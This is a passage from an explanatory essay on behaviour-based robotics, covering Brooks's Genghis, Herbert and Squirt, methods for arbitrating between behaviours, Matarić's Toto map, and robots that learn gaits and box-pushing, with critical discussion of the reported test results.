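| Stepping higher after a leg hits something | 6 | 50 |
| Stepping higher after a whisker touches something | 2 | 52 |
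| Correcting for steep pitch | 2 | 54 |
| Walking only when something moves nearby | 2 | 56 |
| Turning towards the movement | 1 | 57 |

When a foot comes down on an obstacle, the leg's lifting motor keeps pushing towards its target position and tips the body. Two modules per leg counteract this. One measures the load on the motor and discards the high readings that occur while the leg is in the air. The other raises the leg slightly if the load is too high.

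High steps clear more obstacles but slow Genghis down, so it lifts its legs higher only when it detects an obstacle. Another module for each leg measures the load on the swing motor as the leg moves forwards. If the leg hits something, the module sets a higher lift for the next step, after which the lift returns to normal. The two whiskers also trigger a higher lift in the front legs, ideally before the legs hit anything.

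Yielding to high loads created a new problem. When the body tips steeply, the legs at one end carry more of the weight. The modules for those legs respond to the load as they would to an obstacle and raise the legs, which lowers that end of the body and tips the robot further. Each leg reacts as Brooks designed it to, but instability emerges from the combined reactions. Brooks corrected this with two modules that detect steep pitch, one for forward and one for backward tipping, and inhibit the yielding where it would worsen the tipping.

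### The obstacle test

Brooks measured the improvement on a flat surface with a single obstacle 5 centimetres high. Sensors on the robot recorded pitch (tipping forwards and backwards) and roll (tipping sideways) for 12 seconds. He reported the standard deviation of the readings, which is lower when the robot is steadier.

| Controller | Pitch | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Simple walking | 3.592 | 0.624 |
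| With yielding to high loads | 2.325 | 0.451 |
| With correction for steep pitch | 1.921 | 0.458 |

Yielding reduced the variation in pitch by about 35 per cent and in roll by about 28 per cent. By the last stage the variation in pitch had fallen by a further 17 per cent, while the variation in roll had barely changed, as one would expect from modules that respond only to pitch.

The test is very small. Twelve seconds is five gait cycles, and Brooks gives one figure for each version without saying how many runs it is based on, so readers cannot tell how much the figures would vary by chance. The sensors were also coarse, registering only 16 values over a range of about 35 degrees, in increments of more than two degrees. In the last comparison, the higher steps and the whiskers may also have contributed to the improvement, because Brooks had added them before the pitch correction and does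 not say whether he switched them off for the test.

The first drop in pitch is probably real, because it is large and the way the modules work explains it. The difference of 0.007 between the last two figures for roll is too small to mean anything. All the figures measure how steadily Genghis walked, not how often it got over the obstacle or how it would have managed on a pile of rubble.

In his 1990 essay, Brooks attributes Genghis's success on rough ground to its distributed control. He contrasts it with an imagined controller that stores the position of the body and legs in one place, receives a path from a planner, and works out how each leg should move. Genghis has no central store even for a single leg, because separate parts of the network control each leg's two motors. Brooks presents his explanation as a belief ("we believe"), and it is plausible, but the obstacle test compares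 only distributed controllers, and he did not build the centralised one to test on the same robot.

Brooks also took Genghis as evidence in a dispute about how insects walk. Biologists disagreed about how much depends on central control and how much on local reactions in the legs, and some doubted that simple reflexes with little central control could produce walking. Genghis shows that they can in a robot, but finding out whether insects walk this way requires experiments on insects.

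### Following a person

The last three modules of Genghis produce its most deliberate-looking behaviour. Six infrared sensors at the front cover an arc of about 45 degrees and respond to warm, moving objects. One module reports the sensors' activity to another, called Prowl. Prowl blocks the triggers from Walk except for a short time after each report, so the robot stands still until somebody passes and then moves forwards a little.

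The third module, Steer, checks whether most of the activity is on one side. If so, it shortens the backward swing of the legs on that side. Those legs then push the body less far than the legs on the other side, so the robot turns towards the activity. With this module added, Genghis could follow a person walking slowly.

The messages that reach the legs set a limit on how far back a leg may swing. They contain nothing about a person, or even about a direction of travel. Brooks emphasises that the robot follows a person mostly by using modules that would do exactly the same if it were walking for some other reason.

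### Herbert and communication through the world

Unlike Genghis's modules, which exchange messages all the time, Herbert's behaviours sent each other none. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) describes Herbert as a robot whose single goal was to collect empty soda cans and bring them back. It worked in an unmodified office with people moving about. More than 40 behaviours ran on its 24 processors.

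According to Brooks, each behaviour received readings from sensors and sent commands to an arbitration network that drove the motors. One behaviour could override another's command in this network, but it could not pass on what it had detected. The behaviours affected each other mainly by changing something that another's sensors could detect, which Brooks calls using the world as a communication medium.

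Picking up a can shows how it worked:

1. A laser range-finder measured depth in front of the robot, across an arc of 60 degrees and out to about 12 feet (3.7 metres). When the can finder detected a shape like a soda can, it drove the robot until the arm was lined up with it.
2. The robot stopped. The arm's behaviours monitored the rotation of the wheels, and when the wheels were still, the arm began to move.
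3. Sensors on the hand located the can at close range, and the arm moved the hand until there was a finger on each side of the can.
4. The can interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers, and the hand closed.
5. Once the hand had gripped something, the arm retracted.

The arm should start once the robot has stopped in front of a can. The wheel sensors were enough to detect this, so the can finder never sent a signal that a can was ready. Similarly, the arm did not signal the hand to close.

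Because each step depended only on present sensor readings, Herbert could start in the middle of the sequence. If a person held a can between its fingers, the can broke the beam, the hand closed and the arm retracted, as if the robot had found the can on a desk. Herbert needed no separate program for accepting cans from people. A controller following a stored plan would have needed to recognise that the search and the reaching were no longer necessary. Brooks sees this opportunism as a main advantage of the design, along with the ability to react to events such as an object approaching on a collision course. He adds that the steps' independence also let the arm adapt to many different cluttered desks.

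The weakness is that one signal can have several causes. The wheels are still when the robot has reached a can, but also when something blocks its way. On Brooks's description, the arm's behaviours cannot distinguish these cases from the wheels alone and would have to use their own sensors to detect that there is no can. A stapler or a person's finger would also interrupt the beam, just as a can would. Gat quotes a critic, Hartley, who tried the method and found it useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world could mean different things depending on the context. Herbert's designers could accept some ambiguity because an unnecessary arm movement had little consequence. A robot that handled something heavier or sharper would need more information before it moved.

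### Herbert's reliability

Gat wrote in 1998 that Herbert's abilities were impressive even by that year's standards, but "very unreliable". He says there is no record of the robot ever retrieving a can flawlessly from start to finish. In the abstract of his thesis, Connell calls Herbert a "working" robot and lists its tasks: finding cans with the laser, collecting them with the arm, and returning using a compass and proximity sensors. The abstract does not include the number of attempts or successes.

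These accounts can be reconciled. Brooks's summary of what Connell demonstrated lists obstacle avoidance, wall following, recognition of can-like objects, and a set of 15 behaviours that searched for a can with the arm and picked it up. Each of these can work while the complete job still goes wrong. To take invented figures, if five steps in a row each succeeded nine times out of ten, all five would succeed in only about 59 per cent of runs.

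"Flawlessly" is also a strict test for a robot of this kind, because Herbert could retry a failed grasp and might still deliver the can. Gat was not a neutral judge, having worked on Tooth, a competing design that collected cups far more dependably. He concedes that Herbert, which had to find its cans with a laser vision system, was much more ambitious. But no published count of successful deliveries contradicts him, and such a count would be the normal way to judge a robot whose only goal was to fetch cans.

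In 1990, after Connell had finished his work on Herbert, Brooks still listed as unsolved the problem of making more than about a dozen behaviour-producing modules cooperate productively. Herbert had over 40 behaviours. It is good evidence that one behaviour can trigger another through its effects on the world, without any message between them, but it does little to show that a large collection of behaviours linked this way can do a long job dependably.

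### Squirt, a robot that seems to hide

Squirt was the smallest of the MIT robots, at about 50 grams and 20 cubic centimetres. It had one motor, and its control program took up 1,300 bytes. Brooks writes that it acted as a "bug", hiding in dark corners and coming out after a noise to look for a new hiding place nearer to the source.

Two levels of behaviour produced this. The lower level monitored a light sensor and drove the robot in a spiral until it reached a dark place, where it stopped. The spiral needed no steering, because a one-way clutch on the rear axle made the robot turn whenever the motor ran backwards. Once the robot was in the dark, the upper level began estimating the direction of sounds by comparing when they reached two microphones. When a sharp noise was followed by a few minutes of silence, the upper level suppressed the lower one and drove the robot straight towards the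 last noise for a set time. The lower level then resumed, and if the new place was bright, the robot began to spiral again.

Over several such moves, Squirt drifted towards the busiest part of the room. Its program contains no representation of danger, a hiding place or the people who made the noise, and no goal of being near them, though an observer might well call Squirt timid but curious.

### Where the intelligence lies

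Brooks concluded that intelligence is in the eye of the observer. His 1990 essay gives the example of a vision program that combined two unreliable routines. One tracked a patch in the camera image but often lost it, and the other detected motion but produced many false signals while the robot itself was moving. By switching between them, the robot could reliably follow a moving object. It followed a black rubbish bin on a string, a toy car, a pink plastic flamingo, a notebook and a drinking mug. To an onlooker, the robot seemed to be chasing objects, although its program did not represent objects at all.

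The example also offers a way to check such descriptions. If a robot follows people because they are people, it should ignore a flamingo. If Herbert understood that someone was offering it a can, it should behave differently when something else came between its fingers. "It follows people" or "it accepts cans" may predict a robot's behaviour very well in everyday conditions, but the description fails when circumstances change in a way that matters to people but doesn't change the sensor readings.

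Some facts about a robot's behaviour do not depend on who is watching. Genghis turned towards a moving person, and its pitch readings became steadier. Observers add the purpose, such as wanting company or being afraid of the light.

Another answer is that much of the apparent intelligence comes from the surroundings. In 1969 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, considered an ant walking along a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but Simon suggested that the ant is quite simple and that most of the complexity comes from the beach. He imagined an ant-sized machine with a few rules, such as climbing a steep slope at an angle and going round an obstacle it cannot cross. Twenty years later Genghis came fairly close to this. Its steps are regular on a flat floor, but rough ground makes the same 57 modules produce higher steps, pauses in lowering a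 leg and small corrections.

Simon's argument explains why a simple controller can produce complicated movements, but not why some simple controllers cope better than others. In the obstacle test, the robot pitched nearly twice as much with the simple controller as with the best one. The surroundings were the same each time, so the difference came from the modules.

The behaviour also came from the people who chose the parts. Brooks decided that a raised leg should swing forwards and specified the order in which the legs rise. Herbert's arm could start when the wheels stopped because its designers had made the robot stop in front of cans. Squirt waited for a few minutes of silence, presumably because its builders expected whoever made the noise to have left by then. The robots follow these rules but have no record of the reasons for them, so they cannot adjust when a reason no longer applies.

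Brooks accepts that nothing guarantees in advance that useful conduct will emerge from a set of simple behaviours. He compares the designer to a programmer who uses heuristics, the rules of thumb that keep a planner's search manageable. Both rely on "expectations without hard proofs" about the situations that will come up. The comparison is fair within limits, but the designer still has much to do after the first trial. When Genghis sagged on steep slopes, the robot could not detect that its own reactions were the cause. Brooks had to identify the cause himself and add the two modules that stopped the sagging.

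## Deciding which behaviour controls the motors

Herbert's behaviours shared one set of wheels and one arm, so two of them could send conflicting commands at once. Roboticists call the method for settling such conflicts arbitration. The MIT robots mostly relied on suppression. Other researchers added the commands together, let the behaviours vote, or arranged the behaviours in a tree of conditions.

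In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks sets three tests for a good choice of behaviour. Coherence means that the robot does not switch rapidly between inconsistent behaviours or run two at once that interfere with each other. Salience means that the active behaviours suit the situation, so the robot recharges when its battery is low and not when it is full. Adequacy means that the long-term job gets done, so a cleaning robot eventually gets the floor clean.

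The tests can conflict. A robot that responds to every new reading may choose a suitable behaviour each time and still finish nothing. Biologists have observed that even an animal caught between two suitable behaviours may perform a third, unsuitable one. Brooks had no theory linking the tests to the main design decisions, such as whether to fix the priorities in advance, so it helps to compare the methods on a particular case.

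Suppose a robot has a low battery. Its charger is 8 metres away, 60 degrees to the left. The shelf it has to restock is also 8 metres away, 60 degrees to the right. An obstacle is straight ahead. One behaviour avoids obstacles, another drives to the charger and a third drives to the shelf. The robot should pass the obstacle on the left and recharge.

### Fixed priority

Under fixed priority, the designer ranks the behaviours, and the highest-ranked one that is sending a command controls the motors. Brooks describes subsumption as an "almost fixed priority" scheme. He also reports a major criticism of it, that the programming language has no explicit mention of priorities, so a reader has to work them out from the wiring.

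A ranking alone does not account for salience, or how much each behaviour matters at the moment. If recharging always outranks restocking, the robot never leaves the charger. The designer therefore makes the recharging behaviour send commands only when the battery is low, say below 20 per cent. With only this threshold, the robot drives off at 21 per cent and soon has to return. The usual remedy is to add a second threshold, so that recharging starts at 20 per cent and continues until 90.

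Suppose avoidance ranks first, then recharging, then restocking. The obstacle is close, so avoidance controls the motors. It has no information about the charger, so it may turn the robot right. Once the obstacle is off to one side, avoidance stops sending commands and recharging turns the robot left, which brings the obstacle back in front. The robot may turn back and forth several times before it gets past.

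Turning left would have worked equally well for avoidance. In lecture slides on combining behaviours, Kaminka identifies this loss of information as the weakness of priority schemes. An avoidance layer might accept any heading between 20 and 160 degrees, but it sends only the one it rates best. If a higher layer overrides that command, the other acceptable headings are lost too, even if one of them would have satisfied both layers.

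Bryson's *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* describes a problem with coherence in the robot Herbert. When Herbert's arm reached for a can, it blocked the robot's view of the can. The search behaviour would then have taken over and the robot would never have picked anything up, so a timer kept the competing behaviours switched off during the grasp. Bryson regards this as a small breach of the rule against memory, because the running timer records that the robot has made a decision.

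### Adding the commands together

Roboticist Ronald Arkin added the behaviours' outputs together instead of ranking the behaviours. *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation* (Arkin, 1989) describes a controller built from motor schemas, behaviours that each produce a velocity vector (a direction and a speed). The robot adds the vectors, limits the total to a speed it can manage, and drives accordingly. Allen's Avoid module also added forces, but only within one layer. Arkin's controller had no layers, and he called it "soup-like".

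Each obstacle has a schema of its own, which produces a push away from the obstacle's centre. The size of the push depends on the distance *d* from the robot to that centre, the obstacle's radius *R*, the distance *S* at which its influence ends, and a strength *G*, called the gain:

- If *d* is greater than *S*, the push is zero.
- If *d* is between *R* and *S*, the push is *G* × (*S* − *d*) / (*S* − *R*).
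- If *d* is *R* or less, the push is infinite.

In Arkin's simulations, the push also depended on how certain the robot was that the obstacle existed. Below 50 per cent certainty there was no push. Above that, *S* grew with the certainty, so the robot kept further away from obstacles it was more certain of.

When the battery is low, the charger and the shelf each pull with a strength of 1. Their sideways parts cancel, leaving a pull of 1 straight ahead, towards the obstacle. Suppose the obstacle has a radius of 0.5 metres, an influence of 2 metres and a gain of 2. When its centre is 1.25 metres away, it pushes back with a force of 2 × 0.75 / 1.5 = 1. The forces add up to zero and the robot stops, as Allen did at a wall.

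Removing the obstacle does not solve the problem. The robot then drives 4 metres forward to the line between the charger and the shelf, where the two pulls are equal and opposite. It stops there, almost 7 metres from both, and its battery runs down. Each behaviour sends a sensible command, but averaging the commands keeps the robot from reaching either goal.

The designer can raise the charger's gain to 2 when the battery is low. The total at the point where the robot had stopped in front of the obstacle is then a pull of 1 directly towards the charger. But if the gain falls smoothly as the battery fills, the robot leaves as soon as the charger's pull drops below the shelf's. After a short drive, the charger's pull is stronger again and the robot turns back, so vector addition also needs something like the two thresholds.

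Arkin knew that the robot could get stuck and offered several remedies. One is a schema that adds a weak random vector, enough to nudge the robot off a point where the forces balance. Another lets schemas communicate. If an obstacle blocks a sidewalk completely, the schema that keeps the robot on the sidewalk detects that the robot has stopped and reduces its own strength, so the robot can step off and go around. In a hallway the same schema must keep its full strength, or the robot would hit the wall. For dead ends, Arkin set a deadline after which a planner looked for another route.

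Arkin tested five schemas on a robot called HARV. When it ran only the avoidance schema, people could herd it around the laboratory, and when the random schema was added, it wandered. It also got through an outdoor obstacle course. Even at 0.3 to 0.4 feet (about 10 centimetres) per second, HARV swayed from side to side in narrow places, because a complete sonar scan took two to three seconds to process and the robot had moved on by then. Getting through a doorway smoothly required careful choices of gain and angle. The trials show that simple addition can steer a real robot, although Arkin does not give success rates.

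### Voting on candidate commands

In Julio Rosenblatt's Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (DAMN), which ran on Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab vehicles, each behaviour votes on a whole set of commands. A central arbiter then selects the action that best satisfies the votes, "without the need to average commands" (Rosenblatt 1997, *DAMN*). For steering, each behaviour gives every possible turn a vote from −1 to +1. The arbiter multiplies each behaviour's votes by that behaviour's weight, adds up the results for each turn and picks the turn with the highest total.

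With invented votes for five turns, the low-battery case looks like this. The weights are in brackets.

| Turn | Avoidance (0.5) | Recharging (0.3) | Restocking (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left | 0.8 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Soft left | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.15 |
| Straight ahead | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Soft right | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Hard right | 0.8 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

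The robot turns hard left, past the obstacle and towards the charger. The avoidance behaviour's output to the arbiter allows a turn to either side, so the recharging vote determines the direction. Fixed priority would lose the information that either side was acceptable.

If recharging and restocking had equal weights, hard left and hard right would tie at 0.4, and small errors in the readings could flip the choice at every update. To counter this, DAMN had a behaviour that voted against turning in the opposite direction to the current command. Enough votes in favour of a turn can still outweigh a strong vote against it. The speed arbiter instead took the maximum speed each behaviour would accept and used the lowest, so no behaviour could be outvoted.

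Voting can still produce a bad compromise, because it avoids averaging only when the behaviours give low votes to the commands between their preferred ones. Suppose recharging and restocking each give straight ahead a vote of 0.7, because driving forwards brings the robot somewhat closer to both places. With equal weights and no obstacle, straight ahead wins easily, and the robot heads between its two goals, as it did with vectors. In a DAMN example, one behaviour preferred a curvature of 0.040 and another preferred to go straight, and the arbiter commanded 0.033.

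### Spreading activation

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist, wanted the choice of action to emerge from a network, without a ranking or a central arbiter. As Bryson explains, the network has nodes for actions, perceptions and goals. Links between actions represent how far one action requires another to have happened first, and how far it makes another possible. Activation spreads from the perceptions and goals at the same time, and an action runs when its activation passes a threshold.

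On the low-battery robot, the goal of a full battery would activate plugging in, which would pass activation back to driving to the charger. Seeing the charger would also activate driving to it. The robot could therefore carry out the steps in order without a stored plan, and change what it was doing if its perceptions changed.

Toby Tyrrell, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, found two faults in this network. First, he could not set the links so that the steps of one plan reliably followed each other. Related actions often ran in between, so the robot dithered. Second, the network was biased against the act that achieves the goal. That act comes at the end of a chain and usually has fewer links, so it receives less activation than the steps before it. For example, a robot beside its charger might keep adjusting its position instead of plugging in.

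### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree returns to explicit priorities but makes them visible. The program sends a signal called a tick from the top of the tree at regular intervals. Each node that receives the tick returns success, failure or running. The leaves are conditions to check and actions to perform, and two kinds of node above them direct the tick:

- A sequence node ticks its children in order. It stops at the first child that returns failure or running and returns the same result. It succeeds only if all its children succeed.
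- A fallback node also ticks its children in order, but it stops at the first child that returns success or running. It fails only if all its children fail.

For the low-battery robot, the top node could be a fallback with two sequences below it. The first sequence checks whether the battery is low, drives to the charger and charges. The second drives to the shelf and restocks it. While the robot is driving to the charger, the battery check succeeds on each tick and the drive action returns "running", so the fallback doesn't tick the shelf sequence. If someone swaps in a fresh battery on the way, the check fails at the next tick and the robot drives to the shelf instead.

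The designer can put obstacle avoidance inside the driving action, where the destination is known, and have it pass obstacles on the side nearer to the charger. This prevents the swinging that occurred under fixed priority. But every branch that moves the robot then needs its own copy of avoidance, and the designer can easily leave one out.

Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren argued in 2017 that behaviour trees generalise the subsumption architecture. If a fallback node's children are layers in order of priority, and each layer fails when it has nothing to do, the node gives control to the same layer as a fixed ranking would. Trees therefore share some faults with rankings. Only one branch controls a given motor, so preferences in other branches have no effect, and a reading that hovers around a threshold can switch control between branches at every tick.

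### Bryson's test in Tyrrell's world

Maes argued that a hierarchy creates a bottleneck and makes a robot too slow to react. Tyrrell built a simulated world in which researchers could test such claims. In it, a small animal has to find water and three kinds of nutrition, escape predatory cats and birds, avoid hazards such as cliffs, groom itself, sleep in its den and mate. It usually misperceives anything not right beside it. Its score is the number of times it mates in its lifetime, which depends heavily on surviving. Three variants of the standard world change perception, navigation, or how demanding and reliable actions are.

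The network that performed best in Tyrrell's comparison was his extension of one by Kenneth Rosenblatt and David Payton. All its parts run in parallel, and it decides only at the level of individual actions, so it can pick an action that serves several needs at once. Tyrrell considered it nearly optimal. He left subsumption out of the comparison because he thought it was too poorly defined.

Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* compares this network with a hierarchical controller called Edmund. On each cycle, Edmund checks a short list of drives, such as fleeing and mating, in order of priority. It follows the first one whose trigger applies and ignores the details of the others until the next cycle. Some drives, such as looking around for predators, pause for at least five cycles after running so that lower-priority drives can run.

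Bryson's first version only pursued mates. It lived for less than half a day on average but still mated slightly more than twice, which beat Tyrrell's best version of Maes's network. She then added the other drives, watched the animal step by step and corrected its mistakes. For example, it had been freezing in front of cats, which then killed it. To set six thresholds, she ran 4,400 trials with random values and retested the best sets, which raised the average score by 25 per cent.

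The final comparison covered more than 6,600 trials. Bryson also ran both controllers in versions of the four worlds with much less food.

| World | Edmund | Tyrrell's network | Edmund, scarce food | Tyrrell's network, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

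Edmund won in three of Tyrrell's four original worlds and lost clearly in variant 3. Its lead across all four was not statistically significant, so Bryson's conclusion that it performed significantly better is too strong for these worlds. When food was scarce, its average was about 37 per cent higher. Oddly, Edmund's animal mated more often in variant 2 when food was scarce, and Bryson does not explain why.

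The tuning also matters. When Edmund was losing in variant 3, Bryson read the simulator's code to find what was different and revised the controller. Tyrrell had designed both his network and the original worlds, so each side had an advantage. The comparison with less food is more informative because Tyrrell had not prepared his network for it, although the result may depend more on that network's settings than on parallel control in general.

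Edmund was much simpler than Tyrrell's network. It had 26 thresholds, and all but six used one of four standard values. Tyrrell's network had 339 nodes and 264 weights, 75 of which needed values other than 1 or −1. Bryson wrote Edmund's code in about six days. The experiment is good evidence that a hierarchy can react quickly enough when an animal has many goals in a dangerous world, and that it can be easier to get right. It does not show how to steer a robot between obstacles, because the animal chose from a fixed set of actions and the simulator did much of the navigation.

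### Choosing a method

A designer can begin by checking whether the behaviours conflict. In a system by the researcher Bruce Blumberg, the winning behaviour locks only the parts of the body it needs, so one behaviour can make a simulated dog walk while another makes it wag its tail.

If two behaviours need the same motors, the best way to resolve the conflict depends largely on whether a command halfway between theirs would make sense. Averaging two speeds is usually fine, but averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right steers the robot into it. Vector addition suits commands that can be averaged, and it takes little computation. Voting works better for commands that can't be, as long as each behaviour can rate commands it would not choose itself. Fixed priority is enough for a few behaviours with clear ranks. For long jobs with many steps, a behaviour tree is easier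 to read and change than a network of weights.

Carnegie Mellon has ended work on DAMN, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation*, but researchers still blend commands. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors*, combine two controllers for a simulated race car. One follows a planned line and the other steers into open gaps detected by LiDAR, a laser range sensor. They warn that switching at a threshold can make a car oscillate between behaviours when the sensor gives false readings. Instead, a small neural network picks a number α between 0 and 1, thirty times a second, and the car carries out

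command = (1 − α) × line-following command + α × gap-following command.

The network learned by trial and error over 1.2 million simulated steps. Its reward uses much the same criteria as Brooks's tests, adding points for progress and completed overtaking and subtracting them for driving too close to obstacles or changing α abruptly. But the formula still averages the two controllers' commands. If one steers straight at a slower car and the other steers 20 degrees left, an α of 0.5 gives 10 degrees, which may not be enough to miss the car. The network has to learn to avoid such values.

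Many newer robots rely on large learned models, and *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) covers models for handling objects and for moving the whole body. A single model can choose and perform an action without any visible arbitration. Some designers put a behaviour tree around the model to limit which actions it can choose. *SharedKV-BT* (Wake and Wagle, 2026) tested this with a small language model directing a simulated robot to sort four objects into bins. At each stage, the tree offered the model only the actions that made sense there. The robot finished 18 of 30 runs. When the model could choose from all actions at every stage, the robot finished none, because after grasping an object the model kept choosing to grasp again. A second, newer model finished 8 of 10 runs with the restricted choices and none without.

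Wake and Wagle acknowledge that hiding the unsuitable actions would have the same effect, so the benefit comes from restricting the choices, not from the tree itself. The tree also checked whether each step had succeeded before moving on. When they replayed 15 saved decisions from a block-stacking task without this check, relying on the model's own report of success ended the task too early in 10. The check read the positions of objects directly from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to rely on its sensors.

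## Whether such a robot can remember, learn and reason

The robot with the low battery could sense its charger. If the charger were in another room, the robot's controller would need to store something about places out of sensor range to get it there, whatever method of arbitration it used. Allen stored only the direction and distance of its latest goal. Brooks had put map-building at level 3 of his 1986 list, but subsumption modules share no memory, so there was no obvious place to keep a map. Maja Matarić, a student in Brooks's group at MIT, solved the problem on a robot called Toto by making the map out of behaviours.

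### Toto's map

Toto had a ring of twelve sonars and a compass. In *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation*, Matarić (1990) divides Toto's controller into three layers. In the lowest, a few reflex-like rules keep the robot from hitting things and together make it follow the edges of rooms. The second layer detects landmarks such as walls, corridors and areas of clutter. The third builds and uses the map.

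A landmark detector gathers evidence over time, so a single false echo hardly affects the result. If the sonars on the right keep returning short distances while the compass bearing stays steady, the robot is probably following a wall on that side. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks stresses that the detectors respond consistently at a given place even when the robot's position and path vary widely.

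The third layer starts as a stock of identical, unused behaviours. When the detectors report a landmark that matches nothing on the map, one of these behaviours stores the description and from then on stands for that place. It also links to the behaviour for the landmark the robot has just left. A wall running north, a corridor running east and a cluttered corner would become three linked behaviours. The next time Toto enters the corridor, the report "corridor, east" goes to all the behaviours at once, and the one with the matching description becomes active, which marks the robot's position on the map.

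According to Matarić, this step takes constant time, so Toto can find its place among fifty landmarks as quickly as among five. That holds only if the behaviours run in parallel, because a single processor simulating them would take longer with a bigger map.

Two corridors running east would activate two behaviours. In his 1990 essay, Brooks describes how Matarić reduced this confusion in stages, each time by adding behaviours. She first added expectation, which uses the place the robot has just left to predict which landmark should come next. This allowed Toto to find its place on the map again after getting lost. She then added a rough estimate of position, calculated from compass headings over time.

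### Finding a route

A person chose a destination by pressing a button on the robot. The behaviour for that place then sent out activation, which spread from neighbour to neighbour until it reached the behaviour for the robot's current position.

In an invented example, Toto is beside a wall and can reach its destination along either a single 20-metre corridor or three walls of 4 metres each. Each behaviour adds the length of its own landmark to the message and passes it on. The message from the corridor arrives first because it has crossed only one landmark, and its total is 20. The message from the three walls arrives later, with a total of 12. Toto takes the route with fewer landmarks if the behaviour for the wall beside Toto acts on the first message, or the shorter route if that behaviour compares the totals. Matarić's method can find either kind of path, in a time that grows in proportion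 to the size of the map.

Each behaviour stores only the direction of the best neighbour, not the whole route, and the activation keeps spreading while the robot moves. Toto therefore has a next step ready at every place on its map, whereas Shakey's planner produced a list of steps, and a separate program had to work out what to do when the robot strayed from it. If Toto can't reach the goal, it detects the failure, updates the map and looks for another way, as Matarić explains in a 1992 article.

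She tested Toto in a cluttered office over two months, in more than 40 trials. A marker on the robot's base drew its path on the floor, whose one-foot-square tiles served as a measuring grid. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots*, her account of these tests, reports that in about a third of the trials sensor noise caused Toto to follow a boundary without recognising it as a landmark. The error rate per landmark was presumably lower, since a robot passes several landmarks in one trial. A miss does limited damage, because the lower layer keeps following the wall and the detector can try again on the next lap. But a miss may cause the map to link two places that are not neighbours.

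A test in an office is weak evidence about larger buildings. Conradt (2008) later built a similar map for a doctoral thesis, with an independent program for each place. His robot explored a floor of 60 by 23 metres and created about 150 of these programs. Together they guided the robot to things it had come across earlier, with no program in overall charge.

### Learning to walk from falling

Toto learned where things were, but its designers still wrote all its behaviours. Pattie Maes and Brooks worked on a way for a robot to learn when to use its existing behaviours. They tested it on Genghis, for which Brooks had previously written the order of leg movements by hand.

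In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors* (1990), Maes and Brooks describe two kinds of feedback. Touch sensors under the front and back of the robot's body gave negative feedback when it fell onto its belly. A small trailing wheel gave positive feedback when the robot moved forwards. Each behaviour recorded how often feedback arrived while it was active and while it was not. If the results were inconsistent, the behaviour monitored one further condition at a time, such as whether a certain other leg was raised, to find out whether the feedback depended on it.

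Suppose a leg swings forwards 40 times. In 20 of these swings the neighbouring leg is also in the air, and the robot falls 16 times. In the other 20 the neighbouring leg is on the ground, and the robot falls twice. The behaviour then adds "neighbouring leg down" to its conditions for becoming active. All six legs do this at once, and a gait emerges although no part of the controller compares gaits.

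Genghis learned the alternating tripod gait in about ten minutes when its behaviours monitored the possible conditions in a fixed order, and in about one minute and 45 seconds when they favoured conditions that had already proved useful to other behaviours.

Genghis learned quickly in large part because it already had the leg movements and only had to discover which of a handful of yes-or-no conditions mattered. Having six legs also makes falling easy to avoid. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, Taylor tried the algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot, which could not learn to coordinate its legs well enough never to fall over. This is probably because a four-legged robot standing squarely is on the point of tipping as soon as it lifts a foot. It has to shift its weight first, and rules about which legs are up or down don't cover that.

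### A robot that learned to push boxes

Mahadevan and Connell, working at IBM in 1991, let their robot learn the behaviours themselves. OBELIX was a three-wheeled robot about 30 centimetres across. At each step it could take one of five actions, moving forwards or turning left or right by 22 or 45 degrees. Each of its eight sonars gave one bit for whether something was near (9 to 18 inches) and another for whether something was further off (18 to 30 inches). Two more bits showed whether an object was touching the front and whether the motor was straining. These 18 bits have 262,144 possible combinations, and the robot had to learn the best action for each.

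The designers divided the job into three behaviours and gave each its own rewards.

| Behaviour | When it can act | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting unstuck | While the robot is stuck, and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for being free and able to go forwards | −3 for still being stuck |
| Pushing | While the robot is pushing a box, and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for going forwards in contact with the box | −3 for losing contact |
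| Finding | Always | +3 for going forwards and detecting something near in front | −1 for going forwards and detecting nothing near |

The order in the table is also the order of priority. The robot learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q of how good each action is in each situation. After every step it corrects the estimate:

new Q = old Q + β × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

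Here β sets the speed of learning, and γ sets how much later rewards count. In an example with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, all estimates start at 0. OBELIX turns, then drives forwards and detects a box, which earns 3 points. The estimate for driving forwards rises to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The turn earned nothing, but the next time the robot turns in the same situation, it reaches a point where the best estimate is 1.5. The estimate for turning therefore rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 0.68. In this way, earlier actions gain credit for the rewards they lead to. One step in ten was random, to keep the robot trying alternatives.

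Trying every action in each of 262,144 situations would take a robot too long, so Mahadevan and Connell tested two ways of applying what it learned in one situation to others. One reduced the 18 bits to nine and applied each lesson to similar situations. Situations that differed in the touch or strain bit did not count as similar. The other method used statistics to group situations into clusters.

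Each run lasted 2,000 steps. For comparison, OBELIX was also trained on the whole job as one behaviour, with a reward of 1 for pushing and 0 for everything else.

| Method | Steps spent pushing, one behaviour | Steps spent pushing, three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
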